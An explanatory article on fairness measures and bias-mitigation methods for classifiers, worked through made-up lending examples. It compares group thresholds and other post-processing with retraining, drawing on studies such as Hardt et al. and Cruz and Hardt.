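# Making a model fairer under time and compute limits: when post-processing is enough and when retraining is needed

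## Fairness measures and the three places to intervene

Bias mitigation means changing a machine learning system so that it treats groups of people more equally. In these systems, a model learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives each new person a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant on bail. A model can be accurate on average and still make many more mistakes about one group than another. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure such differences and many methods to reduce them. These methods differ greatly in the data, access and computing power they need.

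Suppose a lender has trained a model and is about to release it. The score is the estimated chance that an applicant will repay, and the lender plans to approve everyone who scores 70% or more. Shortly before release, an analyst runs the model on 2,000 past borrowers from two groups, A and B, and compares its decisions with what the borrowers went on to do. (The numbers are made up, and come out round on purpose.)

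| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 750 | 600 |
| Repaid, and the model approves them | 630 | 360 |
| Defaulted | 250 | 400 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves them | 70 | 40 |

The model rejects 16% of creditworthy people in group A and 40% in group B. This is the base model, meaning the trained model before any fairness fix, and the lender has little time to correct it.

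### What to measure

Write Y = 1 for a person who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults, D = 1 for an approval, S for the score and G for the group. P(D = 1 | Y = 1) then stands for the share of repayers whom the model approves. This is the *true positive rate*, or in general the share of people who merit the favourable decision who receive it:

TPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 1)

It is 84% in group A and 60% in group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not merit the favourable decision who receive it anyway:

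FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0)

For the lender this is the share of defaulters who get a loan, 28% in group A and 10% in group B. The *base rate* is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive:

p = P(Y = 1 | G)

Here it is 75% in group A and 60% in group B. Many credit models count default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the false positive and false negative rates. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls this a frequent source of confusion, so a team should agree on which outcome is positive before comparing figures.

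The simplest fairness measure is *demographic parity*, under which each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender's model approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this measure. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it whenever the groups' base rates differ. In the example, such a model would approve 75% of group A and 60% of group B.

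Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that a perfect model always passes. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In lending, this means that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. *Equalized odds* requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

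P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The lender's gaps are 24 points in the true positive rate and 18 points in the false positive rate. With 750 and 600 repayers in the test, the first gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. Gaps measured on small groups are seldom this certain. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag gaps in small subgroups that are essentially noise.

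Both measures use the recorded outcome as a proxy for merit, and it may be a poor one. In the US Federal Reserve credit data that *Classification* analyses, the outcome is whether someone fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account, during a set period. This is a cruder measure than whether the person would have repaid a particular loan. If an outcome reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it do no good.

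*Calibration* concerns the score and not the decision. Among people given a score of 70%, about 70% should turn out positive, and a lender will want this to hold within each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g

The lender's model looks good here. In both groups, 90% of the people it approves repaid, as did 40% of those it refuses. Suppose the two groups' repayment rates also match within narrower score bands. Ordinary training often produces approximate calibration by group, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. But this calibration is not much of a safeguard. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model scoring everyone at their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives a user almost no information. With the lender's cut-off of 70%, such a model would approve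 everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

### Why the measure comes before the method

Calibration and equal error rates cannot in general both hold when base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose the average score is y for repayers and x for defaulters in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the fraction is undefined. Chouldechova (2017) showed a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of approved people who repay, then FPR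 = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR. The lender's PPV is 90% in both groups, so the false positive rate must be a third of the true positive rate in group A and a sixth of it in group B. The two groups cannot match on both rates unless the model approves nobody.

Petersen and colleagues note that these theorems apply only when both requirements fall on the same output, either the score or the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the conditions under which a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates at a single cut-off. The lender's figures meet these conditions if the model can tell repayers from defaulters in group B well enough to reach group A's rates of 84% and 28%. At those rates, 82% of approved people in group B would repay, as would 25% of refused people. A score with just those two values would be calibrated, and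 the cut-off of 70% would fall between them, as it falls between 90% and 40% in group A. However, the score would be much coarser, and approved people would have an 18% risk of default in group B but 10% in group A. Reich and Vijaykumar also give a method for finding more accurate scores that meet both requirements, but the difference in predictive value between groups remains.

A team has to decide which inequality matters most before it looks for a remedy, because a method that closes one gap can leave another open or widen it. The lender's problem is that creditworthy people are not getting loans, which points to equal opportunity. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, suggest the stricter measure, equalized odds, for lending, because a loan that someone cannot repay damages that person's credit record and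 makes the next loan harder to get. But *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal opportunity is compatible with equal predictive value when base rates differ, although false positive rates will then be unequal. The lender could reasonably adopt equal opportunity as its target and monitor the false positive rate in group B, since approving more of that group will probably raise it.

### Where a team can intervene

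*Pre-processing* changes the training data before the model is trained, for example by giving some past cases more weight. *In-processing* changes the training objective or algorithm to enforce fairness during training. *Post-processing* changes a finished model's scores or decisions without changing the model, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) ties the choice of where to intervene to what a team can change. A team that can modify the training data can use pre-processing, and one that can modify the learning procedure can use in-processing. A team that can do neither can use only post-processing, which is often the case for firms that buy a model or call one over the internet.

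| What the method needs | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, and permission to change it | Yes | No, but a sample of scores with known outcomes |
| Training pipeline | Enough access to run it again | Enough access to alter it | None |
| Group labels in training | Yes | Yes | No, but the sample of scores must have them |
| Group labels at decision time | Usually not | Usually not | Usually yes |
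| Computing time | A training run, plus work on the data | A training run, often a heavier one | Very little |

For a team with a finished model, the interventions in the first two columns both require *retraining*, which means fitting some or all of the model's parameters again on the same or new data. A shortage of time or computing power therefore pushes a team towards post-processing.

The row on group labels at decision time can reverse that preference. Hardt and colleagues showed that their adjustment needs only a new applicant's score and group, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives this modest requirement as its reason for focusing on post-processing. But many lenders do not record applicants' groups or are not allowed to use them. According to the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, its post-processing method needs every person's group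 at decision time. Most methods that act before or during training need group labels only while the model is being trained. Some also need them at decision time, such as pre-processing methods that edit people's features according to their group, because they must edit each new applicant's features too.

Each place also has a technical weakness. Changes to the data work with almost any learning algorithm, but Ferrara cautions that they can destroy patterns that were legitimately useful for prediction, with little guarantee of how much accuracy will be lost. In-processing can in principle strike the best balance between accuracy and fairness, because training optimizes both together. But *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as potentially computationally demanding, specific to one type of model and harder to fit into an existing pipeline.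 In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a study of mortgage lending, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) observe that post-processing can use only the information already in the model's outputs. If the score barely separates repayers from defaulters in group B, adjusting the outputs will not add the missing information.

### Standard and custom workflows

A team must also decide whether to use a published method or build its own. In a *standard workflow*, it measures a gap and applies a published method, usually from a software toolkit. In a *custom workflow*, it designs, builds and validates a mitigation for one system.

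Standard methods usually come from two free toolkits, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn. IBM developed AIF360, while Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). AIF360 appeared in 2018 with 71 measures and nine mitigation algorithms: four for pre-processing, two for in-processing and three for post-processing. Fairlearn has fewer algorithms, and most of them work during training. Its one post-processing method can be applied to an already trained model.

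A toolkit saves a team from writing and debugging the algorithm, but the team still has to choose the measure. Early versions of Bellamy and colleagues' web demonstration of AIF360 asked visitors to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one measure from a list of up to five, and even people who knew the field found this overwhelming. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 software projects that used one of 13 fairness libraries, along with 4,212 posts from the libraries' public issue pages. Developers there also struggled to say what fairness meant in their own setting, asked which method to follow, and often did not know how to validate the result. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* guide warns that the library's algorithms guarantee how close they can bring a chosen measure to zero, but that this does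 not make the results fair.

A custom workflow lacks even that limited guarantee until the team establishes one. For instance, the lender might write a training objective that weighs the cost of each default against the gap in true positive rates. The lender would then have to show that the objective works as intended on unseen data and for every affected group before it could tell whether the objective improved on a toolkit method.

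## Setting group thresholds on a finished model

A *group threshold* is a cut-off score that applies to only one group. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose these thresholds for a finished model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of post-processing as a standard tool for matching error rates across groups, and often a first step before a team considers other objectives.

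The lender's first test recorded decisions at only one cut-off, which isn't enough detail to choose new ones. The next example, also with made-up numbers, is a second lender whose model sorts applicants into three score bands.

| Score band | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 360 | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| Middle | 180 | 120 | 100 | 75 |
| Low | 60 | 240 | 50 | 150 |
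| Total | 600 | 400 | 250 | 250 |

This lender approves applicants in the high and middle bands. The true positive rate is 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B, so it turns away 10% of creditworthy people in A and 20% in B. The false positive rate is 0.40 in both groups. Overall, 1,130 of the 1,500 decisions are correct, an accuracy of 75.3%.

### From scores to thresholds

The team starts with held-out data, past cases not used in training. Each case needs a score, a known outcome and a group label.

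The team uses these cases to draw an *ROC curve* for each group, which shows the pairs of false and true positive rates that are possible as the score's cut-off moves. Group A's curve begins at (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody. Approving the high band gives (0.10, 0.60), adding the middle band gives (0.40, 0.90), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). Group B's points are (0, 0), (0.10, 0.40), (0.40, 0.80) and (1, 1). A's curve is higher everywhere between the two ends because the score separates repayers from defaulters better in that group.

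The lender can also reach points between these. Suppose it approves only the high band for a random half of group A, and both the high and middle bands for the other half. The group's rates are then (0.25, 0.75), halfway between the two original points. Other mixtures reach every point in the area between the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the straight lines joining the curve's corners. No rule that uses only the score and the group can get above the upper edge of this area, which is called the curve's convex hull.

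The last step is to choose a point for each group. The team assigns a weight to each kind of error and looks for the combination of points with the lowest total weighted error that its fairness measure permits. Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to have the same true positive rate. Equalized odds requires the points to coincide, so the shared point has to lie inside every group's hull. At each false positive rate, the lowest of the groups' curves then sets the best true positive rate available, so the group with the least accurate predictions limits the result for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to build models that predict well for all groups. A simple numerical search finds the best points under either measure.

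The resulting rules give each group either a single cut-off or two cut-offs and a probability. With two, the lender approves everyone above the upper cut-off, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with that probability. For models that return only a yes or a no, *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a version that calculates four probabilities of reversing a decision, one for each combination of group and original answer.

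### Why some decisions become random

If the lender regards refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter as equally bad, its best rule is the most accurate one. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity exactly lowers A's true positive rate to 0.80. The lender approves A's high band and two thirds of A's middle band, and leaves B's decisions unchanged. A's false positive rate falls to 0.30 and overall accuracy falls to 74.0%.

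With only three bands, the lender has to pick the two thirds at random. A score with finer steps would let it place a cut-off inside the middle band. Hardt and colleagues showed that equal opportunity needs no randomness when the ROC curves are continuous, because one fixed cut-off per group is enough.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy. The best point the groups can share is a false positive rate of 0.40 and a true positive rate of 0.80, which is on B's curve but below A's. A cut-off that gives A a false positive rate of 0.40 also gives it a true positive rate of 0.90, however fine-grained the score is. The lender therefore has to deliberately make its decisions about A worse. It keeps the score rule for a random 80% of the group, approves 8% whatever their scores, and refuses the other 12%. A's true positive rate becomes 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.80, and its false positive rate becomes 0.80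 × 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.40. Accuracy drops to 71.3%, and the lender would refuse about 48 of the 400 high scorers in A at random.

Other lotteries reach the same rates. For example, the lender could approve all of A's high band, 60% of its middle band and 20% of its low band. No high scorer would lose a loan, but the lender would expect to reverse 180 of its original decisions instead of 108. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) presents a method that can approximately meet several fairness measures at once, using the mixture of cut-offs that changes the fewest decisions. By that standard the first lottery is better, although it denies loans to some of the applicants with the strongest scores.

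The random share can be large. An example in Fairlearn's documentation applies equalized odds across racial groups to a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. Asian patients have the highest ROC curve, and the resulting rule ignores their scores 44.5% of the time, instead predicting a return with a fixed probability of 51.1%. It ignores the score 31.1% of the time for Hispanic patients and 7.1% of the time for white patients. The documentation warns that giving people a chance of a positive prediction regardless of their features is unacceptable in some settings.

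If a lender uses a randomized rule, two applicants in the same group with the same score can get different decisions, and nothing about either applicant explains the difference. Fixing the random seed makes the decisions repeatable but doesn't explain them. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) acknowledges that some uses may require a rule without randomness, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat or slightly violates the fairness constraint.

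### Allowing a small gap

Allowing a small gap between groups can recover most of the accuracy lost to exact equality. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) permitted a gap of up to r and showed that finding the best thresholds is then a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly.

The variables are each group's false and true positive rates, FPR_g and TPR_g, so the lender has four. The objective is to minimize the expected cost of errors. If c_FP is the cost of approving a defaulter and c_FN the cost of refusing a repayer, that cost is

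c_FP × P(Y = 0) × FPR + c_FN × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

Here FPR and TPR are the overall rates. The overall FPR averages the groups' rates in proportion to their shares of defaulters, and the overall TPR does the same with their shares of repayers. For the lender, with both costs set to 1, minimizing this amounts to minimizing the number of errors among the 1,500 people:

400 × FPR_A + 250 × FPR_B + 600 × (1 − TPR_A) + 250 × (1 − TPR_B)

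There are two sets of constraints. The first keeps each group's point (FPR_g, TPR_g) inside that group's convex hull, so that thresholds on the existing score can produce it. The second limits the gaps between every pair of groups g and h:

|FPR_g − FPR_h| ≤ r and |TPR_g − TPR_h| ≤ r

Setting r to 0 gives exact equalized odds, and setting it to 1 removes the fairness constraint altogether.

Exact equality requires all groups to share one point, which may be inside the hull for every group but one. Those groups need random decisions that ignore the score. A positive r lets the groups' points differ, so each can move back towards the edge of its own hull. For the lender, at r = 0.05, group B stays at (0.40, 0.80) and group A moves to (0.35, 0.85), which is on the edge of A's hull and differs from B's point by 0.05 in each coordinate. The lender now approves all of A's high band, five sixths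 of the middle band and none of the low band. It chooses at random only within the middle band, and a finer score would remove the need for that. Accuracy is 74.7%, compared with 71.3% under exact equality. At r = 0.10, the original cut-off already meets the constraint.

Real data can show the same pattern. In an example Cruz and Hardt (2024) presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, the gap between groups was initially 0.44 and accuracy was 80.1%. Cutting the gap to 0.05 lowered accuracy to 79.9%, while removing it entirely lowered accuracy to 77.6%. A gap of 0.05 was also enough to remove the randomness in the paper's worked example.

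A team that wants this option has to check whether its software supports it. Fairlearn added a tolerance setting in version 0.13.0, but it does not work for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt's package, error-parity, supports a tolerance for equalized odds.

### Levelling down

None of these fixes gives loans to additional creditworthy people in group B. Both exact rules equalize the true positive rates by taking loans away from 60 repayers in A, and the rule with r = 0.05 narrows the gap by taking loans away from 30. This is called *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

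A search for the most accurate rule will lower A's rate rather than raise B's, because the fairness measure requires only that the two rates match and lowering A's adds fewer errors. To lower A's rate to 0.80, the lender refuses 60 repayers and 40 defaulters from a band where most people repay, which adds 20 errors. To raise B's rate to 0.90, it has to approve 25 more repayers and 75 more defaulters, half of B's low band, which adds 50 errors.

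Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off, is seldom justified. Their main example is cancer screening. Suppose a system misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients, and its designers have already improved detection for Black patients as far as they reasonably can. Missing more cancers among white patients would close the remaining gap but help nobody. They also argue that levelling down uses up an opportunity to improve the position of the group it was meant to help, and that it can stigmatize that group and weaken solidarity between groups.

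Methods that intervene before or during training can also make groups worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code for such methods from Fairlearn and AIF360, and found that it reached parity partly by raising the worse-off group's rates and partly by lowering the other group's. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods improved equal opportunity but lowered the average true positive rate of every group. Reporting only the size of the gap hides such losses, so a team should always check each group's rates.

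Mittelstadt and colleagues accept, however, that taking an advantage from one group can be right when a scarce resource has to be shared, or as a temporary protest. As an example of protest, they cite Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A lender with a fixed sum to lend might appeal to scarcity, but only if the money it withheld from A went to borrowers in B, which does not happen under the rules above.

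Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for each group instead of equal rates. Lowering A's rate then doesn't help, because only B's rate is below the minimum. They tested the idea with group thresholds on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. As they raised the minimum rate of favourable decisions, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. In exchange, accuracy was usually lower for a given gap. The lender's figures show the same trade-off.

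| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 75.3% |
| Equalized odds, r = 0.05 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.35 and 0.40 | 74.7% |
| Exact equal opportunity | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 74.0% |
| Exact equalized odds | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 71.3% |
| Minimum true positive rate of 0.85 | 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.40 and 0.55 | 73.7% |
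| Minimum true positive rate of 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.70 | 72.0% |

Setting a minimum true positive rate of 0.90 closes the true positive gap without taking a loan away from anyone who would repay it, and is still more accurate than exact equalized odds. But this approach suits cancer screening better than lending. A false alarm in screening usually leads to an unnecessary scan. In group B, the lender would make three bad loans for every extra good one, and a default also harms the borrower. A lender that sets a minimum true positive rate should therefore also set a maximum false positive rate. If no threshold meets both limits, the score is not good enough for the purpose.

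### Changing borderline decisions or recalibrating scores

*Reject-option classification* changes only the decisions that the model is least sure about. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, assume that prejudice mostly affects close cases, since a small bias will not change the outcome for a very strong or very weak application. The team picks a number θ between 0.5 and 1 and treats everyone whose score lies between 1 − θ and θ as borderline. Borderline members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision, and borderline members of the other group get the unfavourable one.

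This amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. With θ = 0.6, the cut-off is 40% for the disadvantaged group and 60% for the other. Kamiran and colleagues show that, under this rule, wrongly refusing someone in the disadvantaged group counts as θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as wrongly approving them, which is 1.5 times here. For the other group, the weights are reversed. The rule doesn't randomize decisions, and a team can tune θ on validation data until the gap is as small as the team wants.

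The results can be crude when many people share a score. Suppose the lender's model scores the three bands at 88%, 59% and 22%, which are their repayment rates across both groups combined. A θ below 0.59 changes no decisions. A θ of 0.65 makes the whole middle band borderline, so the lender refuses everyone in it from A and still approves everyone in it from B. The true positive rates become 0.60 and 0.80, so the gap reverses and doubles. Kamiran and colleagues also offer a more cautious version, which compares each borderline person with the most similar people in the other group and copies the decision that most of them received.

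The other variant, *group recalibration*, corrects the scores and leaves the cut-off where it is. The team compares scores with outcomes in each group separately and fits a correction that calibrates the scores in both. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's raw output into a probability. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, includes Platt scaling among its post-processing methods. For the lender, recalibration would change the middle band's score from 59% to 60% in A and 57% in B.

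Recalibration is useful when a model understates one group's chance of repaying, because a single cut-off then holds that group to a stricter standard. But it normally keeps people in the same order within each group, so it cannot improve either group's ROC curve, and it isn't designed to equalize error rates. Recalibration would not change any of the lender's decisions at a cut-off of 50%. At 58%, it would lead the lender to refuse everyone in B's middle band while still approving A's, and B's true positive rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

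## When thresholds do as well as retraining

Hardt and colleagues proved that retraining cannot give a better balance of fairness and accuracy than group thresholds if the base model's scores equal the true probabilities of the outcome, and that it can do only slightly better if the scores are close to those probabilities. This holds even though group thresholds use only an applicant's score and group, while a retrained model can use everything the lender knows about that applicant.

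### The optimality theorem

The true probability here means the share of people with the same features x and the same group g whose outcome is positive:

r*(x, g) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g)

Statisticians call this score *Bayes optimal* because no score computed from the same information has a lower average squared error, but it can still be inaccurate. If a lender knew only applicants' incomes and groups, each applicant's Bayes optimal score would be the repayment rate among people with the same income and group, which would often be a poor predictor of whether that applicant will repay.

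The theorem covers every fairness measure that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. However a team weighs false positives against false negatives, a rule that uses only the Bayes optimal score and the group can match the best rule that satisfies the measure. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, that rule sets thresholds for each group, with randomized decisions where needed.

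The second lender's middle band shows why. It includes 300 people from group A, 60% of whom repaid. Suppose each of them had a 60% chance of repaying. If a retrained model approved 200 of them, perhaps those who had been in their jobs longest, the lender should expect 120 to repay and 80 to default. It should expect the same numbers if it chose 200 at random.

The proof takes any fair model and swaps each applicant's decision for the one the model would give another person, chosen at random from those with the same score and group. If the score is the true probability of repayment, the other features add no information about who will repay, so the swap doesn't change how often each combination of outcome, group and decision occurs. Error rates and costs depend only on those frequencies, so the new rule is exactly as fair and accurate as the original model, and it uses only scores and groups.

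Real scores only approximate the true probabilities, and Hardt and colleagues bounded the loss this can cause. Let d be the largest difference, at any cut-off, between a group's true or false positive rate under the base model's score and the same rate under the true probabilities. If no error has a loss above 1, the best fair thresholds on the base model's score have an average loss at most 2√2 × d higher than the best fair rule of any kind. With d = 0.01, that is at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. A team cannot calculate d, because it does not know the true probabilities, but the bound shows that thresholds do nearly as well as any fair rule when d is small.

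Suppose time in a job does predict repayment, but the lender's model did not capture this. Of the 300 people in A's middle band, the 200 longest in their jobs repay at a rate of 75% and the other 100 at 30%. The band's overall rate is still 60%, so the score looks calibrated. Approving the high band and those 200 people gives a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.225. The lottery for exact equal opportunity, which picks 200 of the 300 at random, gives 0.80 and 0.30. A retrained model that captured the pattern would beat any threshold on the old score.

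### A case where thresholds fail badly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this kind of loss is nearly as large as it can be. Half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and another feature, X, matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. Both are good predictors, and group membership is slightly better.

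The table puts this in lending terms for 2,000 borrowers, with ε = 0.05 and a clean payment record as the feature X.

| | Repaid | Defaulted | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, clean record | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Group A, blemished record | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| Group B, clean record | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| Group B, blemished record | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

A classifier trained only for accuracy approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. Payment records don't change its decisions, because most people in A repay even with a blemished record and most people in B default even with a clean one. The classifier makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 5%, and its true positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

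Post-processing cannot make this classifier both fair and accurate. The classifier gives the same answer to everyone in a group, so post-processing can only adjust each group's chance of approval. Equalized odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups, and approving people at random in this way is wrong about half the time. Approving everyone with a clean record, by contrast, makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and gives both groups a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. In general, the corrected classifier has an error rate of 0.5, while the fair rule has an error rate of 2ε, which approaches zero as ε shrinks.

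One cause is the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A loss that counts wrong decisions depends only on whether each decision is right, so minimizing it does not train a model to distinguish a 99% chance from a 68% chance. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, fails on the same example. A model that estimated the probabilities in the table's last column would not have this problem. The lender could set a cut-off of 80% for A and 20% for B, which would approve exactly the people with clean records. Thresholds would then do as well as the fair rule, as the theorem implies.

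The other cause is a model that is too restricted to use both features. Even with squared loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, a linear model that may use only one feature will rely on group membership, scoring everyone in A at 95% and everyone in B at 5%. Correcting it afterwards gives everyone the same prediction, with a squared loss of 0.25. A fair linear model that uses only payment records has a loss of at most 2ε − 4ε², or 0.09 here. A tight limit on the total size of a linear model's coefficients can have the same effect as limiting it to one feature. This case is a greater concern for a lender that uses a scorecard with a handful of inputs than for one with a large, flexible model.

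Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to enter during training. They also objected that, in general, no finite sample is enough to learn the true probabilities. Their own procedure trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on part of the data, then post-processes it with the rest. But they proved that the training step is computationally intractable in general, so they had to relax equalized odds to make it practical.

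### The main test on real data

Whether thresholds are enough therefore depends on how close real models come to the true probabilities. The main evidence comes from Cruz and Hardt, who trained and evaluated 11,000 models on six tabular datasets. Five came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth came from a survey of medical spending.

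They combined four ordinary learning algorithms (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods wherever the software allowed it. Including the four algorithms on their own, this made 20 options, and they trained each one 50 times on every dataset with different settings.

Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required post-processing to achieve exact equality between groups but allowed competing methods to leave a small gap, which gave those methods a large advantage in accuracy. Researchers also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better at fairness only because its model produced more accurate scores.

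The relaxed thresholds described in the previous section deal with the first mistake. For the second, Cruz and Hardt devised *unprocessing*, which is roughly post-processing in reverse. It takes a model trained to be fair and sets its group thresholds for accuracy alone, ignoring the gap. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.30, while a fairness-trained model has 79% and 0.05. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to only 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and thresholds on it should do at least as well at a gap of 0.05. (These figures are invented.)

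For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and chose the most accurate one on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then set thresholds on that model for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01. The results form the model's *fairness–accuracy frontier*, the best accuracy it can reach at each permitted gap. On separate test data, the frontier matched or beat all 1,000 models on every dataset, within 95% confidence intervals. They found the same pattern with four racial groups and with only the two largest, which is an easier problem. On the income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two.

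The pre-processing methods did worst. One of them, learned fair representations, closed the gaps but lost a great deal of accuracy. Two in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, came closest to matching the thresholds.

The thresholds were applied to the best of 1,000 models, so a lender with a hastily built base model can't assume that they will work as well for it. On three of the five census datasets, that best model came from a fairness method combined with gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods made models fairer by finding more accurate scores, and suggest that their much longer training times may partly explain the gain in accuracy. The lender may need to retrain, but the result suggests retraining for better predictions and using thresholds to make the decisions fairer.

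In response to Woodworth and colleagues, Cruz and Hardt say that such counterexamples do not seem to arise in the datasets they studied. They suggest that gradient boosting probably gives scores close to Bayes optimal on tabular data. This is plausible, but they could not check it directly, since nobody knows the true probabilities in a census survey. Their study is also limited to gaps in error rates and to methods with usable public code, and it leaves out images and text.

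### Other comparisons

Before Cruz and Hardt, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared methods on realistic problems in high-stakes public policy. Later studies mostly favour post-processing too, although each has a narrower scope than Cruz and Hardt's.

The most useful of these studies, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), tests thresholds where the training data are poor. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on synthetic records that imitate real ones, with noise added to limit what the records can reveal about any one person. They applied eight fairness methods from AIF360 to four datasets and three learning algorithms, at 12 levels of privacy. They scored each result by its distance from having no errors and no fairness gap, then compared the best method of each type. Post-processing won 72.8%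 of 11,088 comparisons with pre-processing and 79.2% of those with in-processing.

The margins were small, about 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons covered gaps in true positive rates and approval rates. Overall, the fairness methods did not reduce differences in accuracy between groups. One dataset was COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants and which Cruz and Hardt had refused to use because of severe faults in how it was collected.

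Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing did well because it adjusts predictions directly, while the other methods have to learn their corrections from noisy data. In their main tests, post-processing also used real records to choose its adjustments. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated those runs with privacy-protected records, and again when they tuned the in-processing methods. So thresholds can be the better choice even when the scores are not close to the true probabilities, provided the alternative is retraining on the same flawed data.

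*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for approval rates. Decision rules applied to an ordinary logistic regression clearly beat an in-processing method on the Adult census data, but the comparison covered only one in-processing method and one dataset.

In the experiments of *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), in-processing, which intervenes during training, could reach higher accuracy than post-processing, but in most cases it could not make the gaps between groups as small. The paper attributes this to training under a constraint being much harder to optimize, whereas software can solve the post-processing problem exactly. A team that can tolerate a moderate gap might therefore do better with in-processing.

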